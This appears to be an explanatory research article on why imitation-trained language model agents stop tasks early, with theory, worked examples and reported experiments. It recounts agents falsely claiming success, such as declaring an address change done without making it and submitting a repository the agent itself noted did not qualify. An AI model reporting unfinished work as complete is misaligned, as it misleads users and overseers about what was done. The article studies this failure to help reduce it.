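# Premature termination and shortcut learning in imitation-trained language model agents

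## How agents decide they are finished, and how imitation trains them

A language model agent carries out a task over many steps. At each step, the model reads the state of its environment, such as a website or a code repository, outputs an action and receives the result. It must also output a signal that the task is finished, because in most set-ups only that signal or a cap on the number of steps ends the attempt. Premature termination occurs when the agent outputs this signal before the task is done, while steps that would have helped are still available.

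Developers train many such agents to imitate recorded attempts by a person or a stronger model. A recording shows when the expert stopped, but usually doesn't state what made it right to stop. The model may therefore learn to stop based on whatever tends to accompany the end of a task, such as a certain number of steps, a confirmation page, or a closing phrase, without learning what makes the task complete. This is called shortcut learning. It is one of several possible causes of early stopping, and agents not trained by imitation can stop early too.

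### The agent loop and the stop action

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), an early method for getting a language model to alternate reasoning with actions, describes the agent's loop in a way that still applies. At step $t$ the agent receives an observation $o_t$ and takes an action $a_t$ according to a policy $\pi(a_t \mid c_t)$, which assigns a probability to each possible action given the history so far, $c_t = (o_1, a_1, \ldots, o_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t)$. The full sequence of observations and actions in one attempt is a trajectory. To answer questions from Wikipedia, the agent could search for a page, look up a string on it, or output finish[answer], the stop action. The policy gives the stop action a probability at every step, just as it does for every other action, and the attempt ends the first time the agent takes it.

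Web agents work the same way but have more actions to choose from. In *WebArena*, a widely used set of self-hosted websites for testing agents, these include clicking, typing, scrolling and switching tabs. *ColorBrowserAgent* (2026) lists stop[answer] alongside them as the action that ends the run.

Coding agents often have no named stop action. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's command-line coding agent stops. Each call to the model returns either a request to run a tool or a message to the user. If it returns a tool request, the program runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and calls the model again. The first message without a tool request ends the turn. The stop action is therefore an ordinary message, such as a note that the agent has added the requested file. The main product of the work is usually the code on the user's disk, which may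 not match the message.

Anthropic documents the same rule for its Agent SDK, a toolkit for running Claude's agent loop inside other programs, and illustrates it with a request to fix failing tests. In the first turn, the agent runs the tests and gets three failures. In the second, it reads two files, and in the third, it edits one of them and reruns the tests, which pass. The fourth turn is a text-only reply reporting the fix, which ends the loop. Under this rule, the same reply would also have ended the loop before the edit. A developer can also set an interaction limit, the maximum number of turns the agent may take. A limit of two would have stopped this run before the edit, with an error result and no closing message. The SDK labels a normal ending "success", which means only that the model produced a closing reply, not that the tests pass.

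### Success criterion, stop cue and shortcut

*Thinking vs. Doing* (Shen, Bai and colleagues, 2025) describes a web agent that was told to change a delivery address. The agent opened the address book, where the desired address was displayed, and declared the task complete without changing anything. When asked to think again, it replied that the page only displayed the address. The agent was a prompted Gemma 3 12B, a Google model that the researchers had not yet trained on any web tasks, so the example illustrates the failure but isn't evidence that imitation causes it.

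The task is done when the shop's records hold the new address as the delivery address. This is the success criterion, the condition that the environment or the deliverable must meet. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) built the 812 tasks in *WebArena* around criteria of this kind. If the task is to place an order, the evaluation checks whether an order exists. If the task is to post a question in a forum, a script finds the latest post, opens it, and checks both the forum and the text. If the task asks for information, the evaluation compares the agent's answer with a reference. The agent's route does not matter, since a task of any complexity usually has several good ones.

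An agent cannot run the evaluation script during an attempt, so it has to decide whether to stop from the history alone. Demonstrations can teach it which features of a history predict that the expert stops there. Any such feature is a stop cue, even if it is unrelated to the success criterion. In the address task, a banner confirming that the shop has saved the address is a good stop cue, because saving the address produces the banner. The desired address appearing somewhere on the page is also a stop cue, since an expert who has just changed an address will normally see the new one, and so is the fact that six steps have passed.

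Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, explain in general terms how a network can come to rely on a weaker cue. They trained a small image network to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement but fell to random guessing once the positions changed, because it had learned to tell the shapes apart only by their position.

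Geirhos and colleagues classify decision rules by the data on which they work. Some rules fail even on the training data. Others fit the training data but fail on new samples from the same source, which is ordinary overfitting. A shortcut works on both and fails only on data that differ systematically from the training set, where the intended rule still works. Testing on held-out samples from the same source therefore cannot expose a shortcut. Nothing in the training pictures indicates that the intended rule uses shape rather than position, because both rules fit every picture equally well. Which rule the network learns depends partly on its design. A convolutional network, which processes every region of an image in the same way, could not have learned the position rule. More data from the same source may not help either, since Geirhos and colleagues find that large datasets usually contain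 shortcut opportunities of their own.

For an agent, the rule "stop when the desired address is on the page" would be a shortcut if it fitted all the demonstrations. The rule would also score perfectly on further demonstrations of the same kind. But an agent following it would stop too early on any account whose address book already lists the desired address as a second entry, not yet selected for delivery.

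### How imitation builds a training set

Behaviour cloning is the plainest form of imitation. It starts from trajectories by an expert, often a person, and breaks each trajectory of $T$ steps into $T$ training examples that pair the history up to a step with the action the expert took there. Training then adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to maximise

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid c_t),$$

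summed over all trajectories, which makes the expert's actions as probable as possible. A six-step demonstration of the address task would yield five examples whose correct output is a click or some typing and one whose correct output is the stop action. The expert's stops can also be wrong. When Zhou and colleagues had five computer science graduate students attempt 170 of the WebArena tasks, the students completed 78.24% of them, and half of the failures came from misread instructions, incomplete answers or incomplete work, such as a product form only partly filled in. Anyone who cloned those attempts without checking them would train the model on some stops made with the criterion unmet.

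Distillation replaces the expert with a stronger model, the teacher, and trains another model, the student, on the teacher's trajectories with the same objective. Yao and colleagues prompted Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM model to answer questions by the ReAct method. They took 3,000 trajectories that had ended in a correct answer and fine-tuned the 8B and 62B versions of PaLM to generate the whole trajectory, including the reasoning. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require several Wikipedia passages, the fine-tuned 8B student outperformed the 62B model prompted with any of the methods they tested. Such trajectories also contain patterns in length. Yao and colleagues allowed seven steps on HotpotQA, and only 0.84% of the trajectories with correct answers used all seven. A student trained on such a set would almost never see an attempt reach the seventh step, so it could learn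 to use the step count as a cue to stop. Testing whether it does would require a separate experiment.

Filtered behaviour cloning needs no expert. The model attempts the tasks itself, a checker marks each attempt as a success or a failure, and training raises the probability of the actions in the successful ones. In slightly simplified notation, the objective that Shen and colleagues use is

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}\left[\, \mathbb{1}[R(\tau)=1] \sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid c_t) \right].$$

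Here $\tau$ is a trajectory sampled from the model, $R(\tau)$ is 1 if the attempt succeeded and 0 if not, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ removes failed attempts from the sum. The quality of the stop actions that remain depends on the checker that judges success. In their larger runs, Shen and colleagues used a prompted language model as the checker, with 88.9% accuracy against WebArena's own evaluators. That figure combines attempts wrongly passed and attempts wrongly failed, but every attempt wrongly passed ends in a stop action that training then makes more likely. A checker that examines only the final answer would also pass attempts that reach a correct answer through invented facts or reasoning, which Yao and colleagues found in 6% of the 50 ReAct trajectories with correct answers that they read.

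Reinforcement learning maximises the expected reward $\mathbb{E}[R(\tau)]$ over the model's own attempts, and is closely related to filtered behaviour cloning. Shen and colleagues describe their version of filtered behaviour cloning as the simplest form of REINFORCE, an algorithm that weights the update from each attempt by its reward. With rewards of 0 and 1, failures get zero weight and the two methods are the same. Many reinforcement learning methods, though, first subtract a baseline such as the average reward, so failures also affect training. Suppose the model attempts the address task four times and changes the address once. Filtered behaviour cloning trains on the one success and discards the three failures. With the average reward of 0.25 as the baseline, the success gets weight 0.75 and each failure gets −0.25, so training directly lowers the probability of stopping at the address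 book. It also lowers the probability of the sensible clicks that led there, because the single reward at the end applies to every action in the attempt. Shen and colleagues chose the version without negative updates because it trains stably.

Basic behaviour cloning and distillation never penalise the student for ending its own attempt too early, because the student does not act during training. The objective scores only how well the student matches recorded actions, one step at a time. *WebAgent-R1* (2025) instead trains web agents by reinforcement learning over whole attempts and scores them only on whether they reach the goal. Even with this kind of reward, an agent learns the success criterion only as accurately as the checker measures it.

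### What can happen at the end of an attempt

Two facts about an attempt matter here: whether the success criterion holds when it ends, and how it ends.

| | Stopped with a success claim | Stopped with an admission of failure | Never stopped; the interaction limit ended the attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Criterion met** | Correct completion | Mistaken admission | Over-persistence |
| **Criterion unmet** | False success claim; also premature termination if useful steps remained | Premature termination if useful steps remained; otherwise a justified stop | Out of steps; over-persistence if further steps had stopped helping |

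The address example belongs in the lower left cell, where both labels apply to it. Over-persistence means continuing after the criterion is met or after further steps have stopped helping. It can also go unnoticed in the upper left cell, as when an agent changes the address, browses the shop for ten more steps and then stops. Some final messages fit none of the columns. For example, Bolin points out that a coding agent may end its turn with a question to the user.

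Other taxonomies define these failures slightly differently. *Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses "Premature Termination" for any stop before the task is fully complete, whether or not the agent could still have done anything useful. It splits over-persistence into "Termination Miss", which means continuing after the task is complete, and "Step Loop", which means repeating earlier steps without justification.

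A false success claim is a report of completion that the environment or the agent's own record contradicts. In one example of the latter, an agent trained by Shen and colleagues had to find a GitHub repository from 2022. It found one from 2021, wrote that the repository did not meet the criterion, and submitted it anyway.

False claims and early stops often occur together, as in the address example, but either can occur alone. An agent that uses its last permitted step to falsely report success has not stopped early, because it had no steps left. The program around the agent can also make an unfinished attempt look finished. In one variant tested by Yao and colleagues, if the agent had not answered within the step limit, a different method took over, which sampled 21 chains of reasoning from the model without any searching and returned the majority answer. The user gets an answer although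 the agent never stopped, and the attempt would count as finished in a tally of answers delivered.

*WebArena* reports the opposite case, an early stop with no claim of success. Some of its tasks are deliberately impossible, such as finding the contact number of a shop that does not publish one, and the correct response is to report that the task cannot be done. Zhou and colleagues therefore told their agents to stop if they believed a task was impossible. GPT-4, with two worked examples in its prompt, declared 54.9% of the feasible tasks impossible. When the researchers removed the instruction, the same model's success rate on feasible tasks rose from 8.63% to 13.02%, but the share of impossible tasks it recognised fell from 77.78% to 44.44%.

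## Theory: why copying an expert's stops need not teach what success is

Behaviour cloning trains a student to stop where the expert stopped. Several different stopping rules may fit the same recordings equally well, and only some of them depend on whether the task is done. Which rules fit depends on the histories in the training data, so it matters how developers cut and filter the data. It also matters whether the expert knew things the student cannot see.

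### The stop inside the cloning loss

Dang, Just and Jia (2026), in *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, train agents that work in a command-line terminal by minimising the cloning loss. Apart from a constant factor, it is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_{(h,\,a)} -\log \pi_\theta(a \mid h),$$

summed over every recorded pair of a history $h$ and the expert's next action $a$. This is the cloning objective from before with its sign reversed, so training makes it as small as possible.

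To see what the loss teaches about stopping, separate the stop action from all the others. Let $s_\theta(h)$ be the probability that the student stops after history $h$. Where the expert stopped, the step adds $-\log s_\theta(h)$ to the loss. Everywhere else it adds $-\log(1-s_\theta(h))$, plus a term for the choice among the remaining actions. The part that concerns stopping is therefore an ordinary yes-or-no classification loss:

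$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{stop}} = -\sum_{\text{expert stopped}} \log s_\theta(h) \;-\sum_{\text{expert continued}} \log\bigl(1-s_\theta(h)\bigr).$$

With enough data, the best value of $s_\theta(h)$ is simply the fraction of times the expert stopped after that history.

The success criterion does not appear in this formula. Let $C(h)$ be 1 if the criterion holds after history $h$ and 0 if not, and let $K(h)$ be 1 if some stop cue, such as a thank-you page, is present after $h$ and 0 if not. Suppose that in the data both are 1 at every stop and 0 at every earlier step. Then the rules "stop when $C$ is 1" and "stop when $K$ is 1" give every recorded action the same probability, so their losses are identical. More data of the same kind would not change this. Statisticians call this non-identifiability, because we cannot tell from the data which rule produced them.

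Two kinds of history would distinguish stopping on the cue from stopping on the criterion. In the first, the cue is present but the criterion is unmet, and the expert continues. For example, when the task is to change a delivery address, the account's address book may already list the desired address without it being selected. In the second, the criterion is met without the cue, and the expert stops, as when the shop saves the new address but doesn't display a confirmation.

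A student will learn to stop at a cue only if the cue accompanies every success and is absent while the expert is still working. If the desired address often appears on the page halfway through a demonstration, training penalizes a student that stops at the sight of it at each of those steps. The riskiest cues are those that appear only at the end, like a closing phrase. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) showed for driving and control that a clone that follows a misleading correlate can do well on held-out expert data and still fail once it acts on its own.

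The stop is also a small part of what the student has to fit. A 50-step demonstration contains one stop and 49 other actions, most of them surrounded by text. In *Teaching Agents in Their Own Style*, Ishmam and Marino (2026) had a strong teacher model rewrite the failed steps of small web agents, including the reasoning. The actions that fixed the failures accounted for only a few percent of the training loss on these rewrites, and most of the rest came from the wording of the reasoning. A student could lower its loss considerably on such text without improving its stopping rule.

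A good average score per step can therefore hide poor results on whole tasks. *WebCanvas* (Pan, Kong and colleagues, 2024) ran several models on the same 40 web tasks, first against recordings and then on live websites. MindAct, a model trained on recorded demonstrations, got 44.3% of the recorded steps right, while GPT-4, which had no such training, got 28.4%. On the live sites, GPT-4 reached 41.1% of the milestones that the tasks required and MindAct only 25.5%. This reversal shows that step accuracy on recordings can be a poor predictor of finished work, but it may have little to do with stopping, because the websites had changed since the recordings and the two tests used different measures.

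Finally, a training set made up only of successes contains no examples of wrong stops. The many steps at which the expert continued do teach the student not to stop on an obviously unfinished page. But the student sees few demonstrations of what to do in the harder case, where the work looks finished but is not, because the expert rarely gets into that position.

Newman, Hewitt and colleagues (2020), in *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation*, found a version of this problem in small recurrent networks that generate strings of balanced brackets. Such a string may end wherever no bracket is open. But the training set held only long strings, of 88 to 116 symbols in one condition, so the end-of-sequence marker never appeared at the earlier points where a string could have ended. The networks trained to predict the marker organized their internal states by position in the string, which the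 bracket rule does not require.

Newman and colleagues then tested the networks on strings about ten times as long. Networks trained with the end marker scored 0.60 on choosing the right closing bracket, against 0.86 for networks trained on the same strings without it. The score measures only the choice of brackets, because the networks were not allowed to end the strings themselves. Newman and colleagues suggest that predicting the end forced networks to track length, and that this tracking failed beyond the lengths seen in training. The difference was less consistent in German-to-English translation. The experiment is evidence that learning where training sequences end can make a network track position, though in a much simpler setting than an agent's.

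### Cutting, discarding and filtering

Data preparation can create a shortcut. In an invented example, an expert completes 100 tasks, of which 50 need 5 steps and 50 need 15, and a student decides whether to stop only by counting steps.

If the developer keeps all the data, 100 histories reach step 5 and half of them end there. The counting student does best by stopping at step 5 with probability one half. Its loss is then $\log 2$ for each of the 100 histories, or about 69 in total using natural logarithms, while a student that recognises the criterion has zero loss. Training therefore favours any feature that separates the finished tasks from the unfinished ones at step 5.

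Long trajectories take a lot of compute to train on, so the developer might cut each one off after step 10. This doesn't change the data at step 5, where half of the 100 histories still end, and counting steps still fits badly. But the student now learns nothing about steps 11 to 15, and its training data no longer include the end of any long task.

If the developer instead discards every task that the expert hasn't finished by step 10, only the 5-step tasks remain. Both "stop at step 5" and the success criterion then fit the data perfectly. A student that learned the "stop at step 5" rule would stop every 15-step task ten steps early.

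| Treatment of the data | Histories that reach step 5 | Share that end there | Lowest loss from counting steps | Evidence about steps 11 to 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 100 | 50% | about 69 | 50 tasks, each ending at step 15 |
| Cut at step 10, keep the beginnings | 100 | 50% | about 69 | none |
| Discard tasks unfinished at step 10 | 50 | 100% | 0 | none |

Discarding only some of the long tasks would weaken the pressure to find a better rule but not remove it. If 5 of the 50 long tasks stayed in the data, 50 of the 55 histories at step 5 would end there, and the lowest loss achievable by counting steps would be about 17.

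Real training sets go through both operations. Dang and colleagues use only completed trajectories and train on the first 4,096 to 16,384 tokens of each. They also prove a bound in which longer supervision reduces the error from unseen late steps but makes the student's policy harder to estimate. Ishmam and Marino give the teacher a fixed budget of actions per task and keep only the trajectories that earned the reward. This removes every step of any task the teacher could not complete within the budget, including the early ones. The effect on stopping would depend on how many long tasks are lost this way.

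Training on a model's own attempts adds actual mistakes to the data, even after filtering. Suppose a model makes 1,000 attempts, ends each one itself, and succeeds in 300. A judge accepts 90% of the successes and 10% of the failures. It keeps 270 successes and 70 failures, so about 21% of the 340 stops in the new training set come from failed attempts. These numbers are invented too, but the judge is slightly more accurate than the one Shen and colleagues used for their web agents.

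The mix is worse for a weaker model. If only 100 of the 1,000 attempts succeeded, the same judge would keep 90 successes and 90 failures, so half of the stops would be false. Random errors by the judge would make the student somewhat too ready to stop in general. If the judge errs mostly on attempts that end on a convincing page, the student is repeatedly trained to stop at such pages.

*Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues for on-policy distillation when the expert's own feedback is noisy. In this method, the student writes the text and the teacher scores it, so the teacher can penalize stops that the student itself makes.

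### Why a wrong stop is so costly

An agent can usually recover from clicking the wrong link, but not from stopping, because it gets no further turn. Even a small rate of false stops therefore adds up quickly over a long task. If an agent has a 1% chance of stopping falsely at each step, independently of the other steps, it gets through $n$ steps without a false stop with probability $0.99^n$. That is 95% for 5 steps, 86% for 15 and about 60% for 50. To reach 95% on 50-step tasks, the agent would need a false-stop rate of about 0.1% per step. On a test that scores single steps, agents with false-stop rates of 1% and 0.1% would score almost the same.

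A well-known result in imitation learning describes how errors of any kind build up. Consider a task of $T$ steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and let $J(\pi)$ be the expected total cost of a policy $\pi$. Suppose a clone disagrees with the expert $\pi^*$ with probability $\epsilon$, on average over the states that the expert visits. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the bound

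$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon.$$

The clone can make its first mistake at any of $T$ steps. That mistake can take it into states the expert never visited, and because it wasn't trained on those states, it may keep making mistakes for up to $T$ more steps. Multiplying these two numbers gives the factor $T^2$. This is an upper limit, and many tasks stay well below it, but Ross and colleagues note that on some problems the total error does grow with the square of the task's length.

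False stops produce the same pattern if we measure error by the number of steps the agent should have taken but did not. With a false-stop rate of 1% per step, the agent leaves about 0.5 steps undone on average in a task with 10 steps of work, and about 11 in a task with 50. It therefore leaves about twenty times as much work undone when the task is five times as long. The bound for 50 steps is 25.

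Ross and colleagues also prove a better bound for mistakes that an expert could repair:

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\epsilon.$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the rate of disagreement in the states that the clone itself visits, and $u$ is the most that one mistake can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert could recover within a few steps, $u$ is small and the cost grows only in proportion to $T$. After a false stop, the expert has no attempt left to take over, so $u$ is the cost of all the remaining work. This can be as large as $T$, in which case the better bound offers no improvement.

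The same paper introduces DAgger, a training method in which the learner acts and the expert labels the states the learner reaches. If the learner stops at an address book that shows the right address, the expert labels that state "continue". This adds the example that a collection of expert successes lacks.

### When the expert knew more than the student can see

In the cases so far, the student could in principle tell from its history whether the task was done. But sometimes the expert had information that was never recorded. *Bridging the Imitation Gap* illustrates the general problem with an example set in a corridor.

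In an example from *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (2020), the student starts in the middle of a corridor with the goal at one end. The teacher can see the goal and walks straight to it. The student sees only nearby squares, so until it reaches an end, its observations are the same whether the teacher goes left or right. It can therefore only learn to go each way half the time. The student learns the teacher's policy averaged over the information that only the teacher has.

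A sensible agent with such limited sight would walk to one end and turn round if the goal was not there. Cloning can't teach this, since a teacher who sees the goal has no reason to search for it. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) identifies this lack of exploration in the demonstrations as the central difficulty. When an agent must decide whether to stop, the missing exploration is checking whether the task is done. An expert who already knows that an order went through will not open the order history to find out.

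In another invented case, a person demonstrates how to upload a large file. The web page looks the same throughout, but the person can see a light on the server that turns green when the upload finishes. At each look, an upload that was still running has a one-in-four chance of having finished, and the person stops as soon as the light is green. The recording includes the page but not the light. A quarter of the recorded histories that reach any given look end there. The clone learns this average, so it stops with probability one quarter at each look, whether or not the upload has finished.

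The clone stops before the upload is complete in about 43% of its attempts, even though its stops have the same distribution over time as the expert's and its cloning loss is the lowest possible for a student that sees only the page. *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, describes this behaviour as equivalent to guessing the missing fact and then acting as confidently as if the clone had observed it. In the upload case, the clone would report a finished upload in the same words the expert used, so the report would give no warning that it had stopped early.

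The essay extends the argument to students that see everything the expert saw but reason less well. A person who is good at mental arithmetic seldom uses a calculator, and a clone that is bad at it will copy this habit. A gap in reasoning is the more likely problem in distillation, since teacher and student often receive the same text. A strong teacher may see that an edit fixes a bug and stop without running the tests. A weaker student that copies the stop skips a check it needed. Conversely, a student that knows more than its demonstrator will copy checks it doesn't need, which is a mild form of over-persistence.

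### When an agent treats its own statements as evidence

Language model agents usually write text as they work, and that text stays in their history. In an expert's trajectory, the sentence "I have changed the address" is good evidence that the address has changed, because the expert wrote it after making the change. The sentence is also a reliable cue for when to stop. If a student writes it without having changed the address, it puts the same cue into its own history and may stop too early.

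Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, analyse this error with a game in which one of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on the expert's games learns, correctly, that whichever box the expert opens contains the prize. Now the model plays. It doesn't know where the prize is, so it picks a box at random. It then predicts that the box contains the prize with certainty, because in its training data an opened box always did. In symbols, the model uses

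$$P(\text{prize} \mid a) = 1 \quad\text{when the correct value is}\quad P(\text{prize} \mid \mathrm{do}(a)) = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

The notation $\mathrm{do}(a)$ marks an action the model chose itself. Since the model had no information about the prize's location when it chose, its action is not evidence of where the prize is. Ortega and colleagues call the mistake of treating it as evidence a self-delusion.

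Feedback does not always correct the error. In a second example, a player repeatedly pulls one of five levers. The best lever pays out 75% of the time and each of the others 25%. The expert pulls the best lever with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. Suppose a model of this expert pulls lever 3 and gets nothing. The missing payout should divide the odds that lever 3 is the best, relative to any other lever, by three. But if the model treats its own pull as the expert's, the pull multiplies those odds by six. The odds therefore double, and the model becomes more confident in lever 3 after it pays nothing.

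Ortega and colleagues show three simulated runs of 20 pulls in which the model makes this error. In one, it pulled a bad lever 19 times although it paid out only five times. In another, it also settled on a bad lever, and in the third it found the best one. When the model treated its pulls as its own choices, by the end of all three runs it was mostly pulling the best lever.

The argument also applies to language models, since the same history contains text by the model and text by other people. Ortega and colleagues show that if the expert acted on information hidden from the student, cloning expert trajectories leaves the bias in place, however large the model and the dataset are. Their proposed remedy resembles DAgger. The student acts, and the expert, who knows the hidden information, shows what it would have done at that point.

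Memory limits give an agent more reason to rely on its own statements. Web pages are long, so Ishmam and Marino show each agent only the latest page and everything the agent has written so far. In one of their tasks, an agent has to buy several products and report a confirmation code for each. Once it leaves a confirmation page, its own text is the only record of the purchase, so it can't use the rest of the history to catch an error in that text.

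In that set-up the teacher works under the same limits as the student. The student can go wrong even if the teacher has no hidden knowledge, simply because the teacher's notes are more accurate. A student that learned from reliable notes to trust its history will also trust its own less reliable notes. This mistake is simpler than the one in the game with the boxes, but it leads to the same early stop.

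Later observations can correct a false belief. After writing that it has changed an address, an agent might open the account page and see the old one. Stopping removes that chance, and agents tend to announce completion just before they stop. In coding agents of the kind that Bolin describes, the announcement and the stop are the same message, so the danger comes from earlier statements, such as a note several steps before the end that the tests pass. The lever simulations used an exact probability model rather than a trained network, so they don't measure how often trained agents are misled by their own statements in this way.

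### When cloning does learn the criterion

These arguments do not show that cloning must fail. A student trained by cloning can learn the success criterion if it can tell from the history whether the criterion holds and the data distinguish the criterion from its cues. According to *RAIL* (2026), the first requirement is met if, given what the student observes, the teacher's action does not depend on anything else the teacher observes. The teacher's policy is then a function of the student's observations alone, so a student with enough capacity can match it exactly.

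Data that meet the second requirement penalise a shortcut heavily. A student that stops with 99% probability whenever the desired address is on the page incurs a loss of $-\log 0.01$, or about 4.6, each time an expert sees the address and carries on. A student that follows the criterion with equal confidence incurs a loss of about 0.01 at the same step. Even with a modest number of such steps, dropping the shortcut clearly lowers the training loss, although a large network might instead memorise a handful of them as exceptions.

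In the bracket experiment, Newman and colleagues fitted a linear classifier to the internal states of their trained networks to predict, at every position, whether the string could end there. The labels also marked early points where no bracket was open, which separated the real rule from length. The classifier was always right on strings of the training length. On strings about ten times as long, it was right 90% to 97% of the time, even for the networks trained with the end marker. Those networks had represented the information needed to end a string correctly, but their training data did not require them to use it at the early points.

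Despite the $T^2$ bound, cloning does not always need more data as tasks get longer. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that with the logarithmic loss used here, the number of demonstrations need not grow with the length of the task, provided that the total reward for an attempt is bounded and the student's policy class includes the expert's policy. Many agent benchmarks satisfy the first condition because they give 1 for a completed task and 0 otherwise, so an early stop loses at most 1, however much work it leaves undone.

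This result applies when the agent works on the same mixture of tasks that the expert demonstrated. Even a shortcut then does little harm, because it agrees with the criterion on nearly everything the agent meets. The result does not apply if the long tasks are discarded, because an agent trained only on the 5-step tasks and then given 15-step ones is working on a different mixture.

Self-delusion weakens under similar conditions. Ortega and colleagues expect its effect to be negligible when the observations reveal enough about what the expert knew. Experts can help by making their checks visible, such as by reloading the account page before they stop, so that the history shows whether the address has changed. But if every recorded check succeeds, the data again fit both "stop if the page shows the new address" and "stop after reloading the page". To tell these rules apart, the student needs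 demonstrations in which the check fails and the expert goes back to work.

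## Experiments that vary how much of each task the agent sees in training

If an agent learns when to stop from the attempts in its training data, changing the length of those attempts should change when it stops. Two groups have tested something close to this. Shen and colleagues limited the number of steps a web agent could take in training and kept only the attempts that succeeded within that limit. Dang and colleagues trained terminal agents on only the opening part of each teacher trajectory and varied its length. Both groups report that the agents that saw the least of each task stopped early. But neither group counted premature stops, and in both experiments the agents that saw less of each task also had less training data.

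### Web agents trained with a step limit

Shen and colleagues randomly chose 62 of WebArena's 812 tasks for testing and kept the other 750 for training. They trained Gemma 3 12B in several rounds of filtered behaviour cloning and compared limits of 5, 10 and 20 steps per training attempt. In the test, every agent could take up to 30 steps. WebArena tasks typically need about six steps, so a limit of 5 keeps successful attempts at many of them out of the training data.

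The agent with a limit of 5 improved quickly and then got worse as training went on. In the test, it often stopped prematurely, with plenty of steps left. Shen and colleagues don't report how often this happened.

The agent with a limit of 20 learned to go back and try random links because its early successes included a lot of wandering, and it took several rounds to recover. Longer limits helped on the content management site, where tasks require exploration, but made little difference on the forum.

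A limit of 5 steps discards all longer attempts, which in theory makes the step count a reliable cue to stop. The agent could have used this cue because its history included all its past actions, even though it saw only the most recent pages. The limit does not directly reward false stops, since an attempt that stops falsely at step 5 and one that runs out of steps both fail and drop out of the data. If the limit caused the early stopping, it did so through the remaining successful attempts, all of which ended by step 5.

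Shen and colleagues point out that a short limit also leaves the agent with much less training data, because fewer attempts succeed and each success is shorter. They used the same training settings for every limit, and they note that a lower learning rate could reduce the decline but would not fix the shortage of data. An agent that keeps training on a small set of easy successes might get worse for that reason alone. One way to check would be to train another agent on an equally small set of successes chosen without regard to length, but they did not run this control.

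### Asking the agent to check again

The same model also stops too early without any training on web tasks. Shen and colleagues showed this by prompting the agent, whenever it took its stop action, to look at the page and think again before either confirming its answer or continuing with the task. The agent changed its action about a quarter of the time.

One such check raised the success rate from 23.81% to 26.14%, averaged over three runs. Repeated checks raised it to at least 28%. On 62 tasks, a single check therefore gains one or two tasks, and several checks gain about three. Making the agent think longer before each action gave 24.81%, and taking a majority vote among several sampled actions gave 25.03%. Shen and colleagues explain the difference by saying that further steps bring in new information, whereas further thought only reorganises what the agent already has.

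The prompt also led the agent to check its answers repeatedly, which sometimes made it replace a correct answer with a wrong one, and success on the map tasks fell. The overall gain is the number of failures the prompt fixed minus the number of successes it spoiled, so it doesn't measure how many stops were premature.

Shen and colleagues later applied the prompt to an agent at several points in its training. The prompt helped most in the early rounds, when they say the agent was more biased towards stopping prematurely, and helped only modestly by the end. This is indirect evidence that the right kind of training can reduce early stopping.

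### Raising the limit during training

That agent had trained with a step limit that grew from round to round. Shen and colleagues compared two schedules for raising it. The fast one allowed 10 steps in the first round, 20 in the second and 30 from then on. The slow one added one step per round and reached 19 in the tenth. After ten rounds, the success rate was 32.25% with the fast schedule and 29.50% with the slow one. The fast schedule beat a fixed limit of 20 by nearly three percentage points.

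Shen and colleagues suggest that seeing long attempts early keeps the agent from settling on shortcuts, such as always taking the shortest path. This is plausible, but the schedules' results differ by less than two of the 62 test tasks.

They then trained agents on much larger sets of synthetic tasks and tested them on all of WebArena and on 427 tasks from WebVoyager, a benchmark that uses real websites.

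| Step limit in training | Success on WebVoyager | Success on WebArena |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 55.8% | 18.3% |
| Fixed at 10 | 59.1% | 23.8% |
| Fixed at 30 | 45.2% | 19.0% |
| Growing from 10 to 30 | 64.8% | 26.1% |

The agent with a fixed limit of 10 took fewer and fewer steps as training went on. The agent with a fixed limit of 30 began to explore aimlessly and ended up worse on WebVoyager than the untrained model. With the growing limit, attempts got shorter at first, then longer once the limit reached 30, as the agent went back and started new searches more often.

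Results on individual websites show that shorter attempts are not always premature. On the recipe site Allrecipes, the growing limit led to 57.1% success and the fixed limit of 10 to 25.7%. The fixed limit did better on GitHub, with 70.9% success against 45.2%, and also on Amazon. Shen and colleagues found that the growing-limit agent sometimes left such sites for a search engine when the site's own filters would have been enough.

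### Terminal agents trained on the beginnings of trajectories

Dang and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B on 59,407 trajectories generated by a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3.2. The trajectories come from a collection that Pi, Lam and colleagues built for terminal agents in *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026). At each step, the agent writes an analysis, a plan and some commands, and marks in a field whether the task is complete. Marking the task as complete is the stop action.

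Dang and colleagues made four versions of the training data by cutting every trajectory after about 4,000, 8,000, 12,000 or 16,000 tokens, and trained one model on each version. They tested the models on Terminal-Bench 1.0, with eight attempts at each task.

| | 4K | 8K | 12K | 16K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 78 | 97 | 111 | 110 |
| of these, after an error | 61 | 72 | 82 | 83 |
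| of these, without an error | 17 | 25 | 29 | 27 |
| Tasks solved at least once | 24 | 25 | 29 | 26 |
| Tasks solved in six or more of eight attempts | 4 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| Training time in hours | 10.2 | 21.7 | 35.4 | 50.8 |

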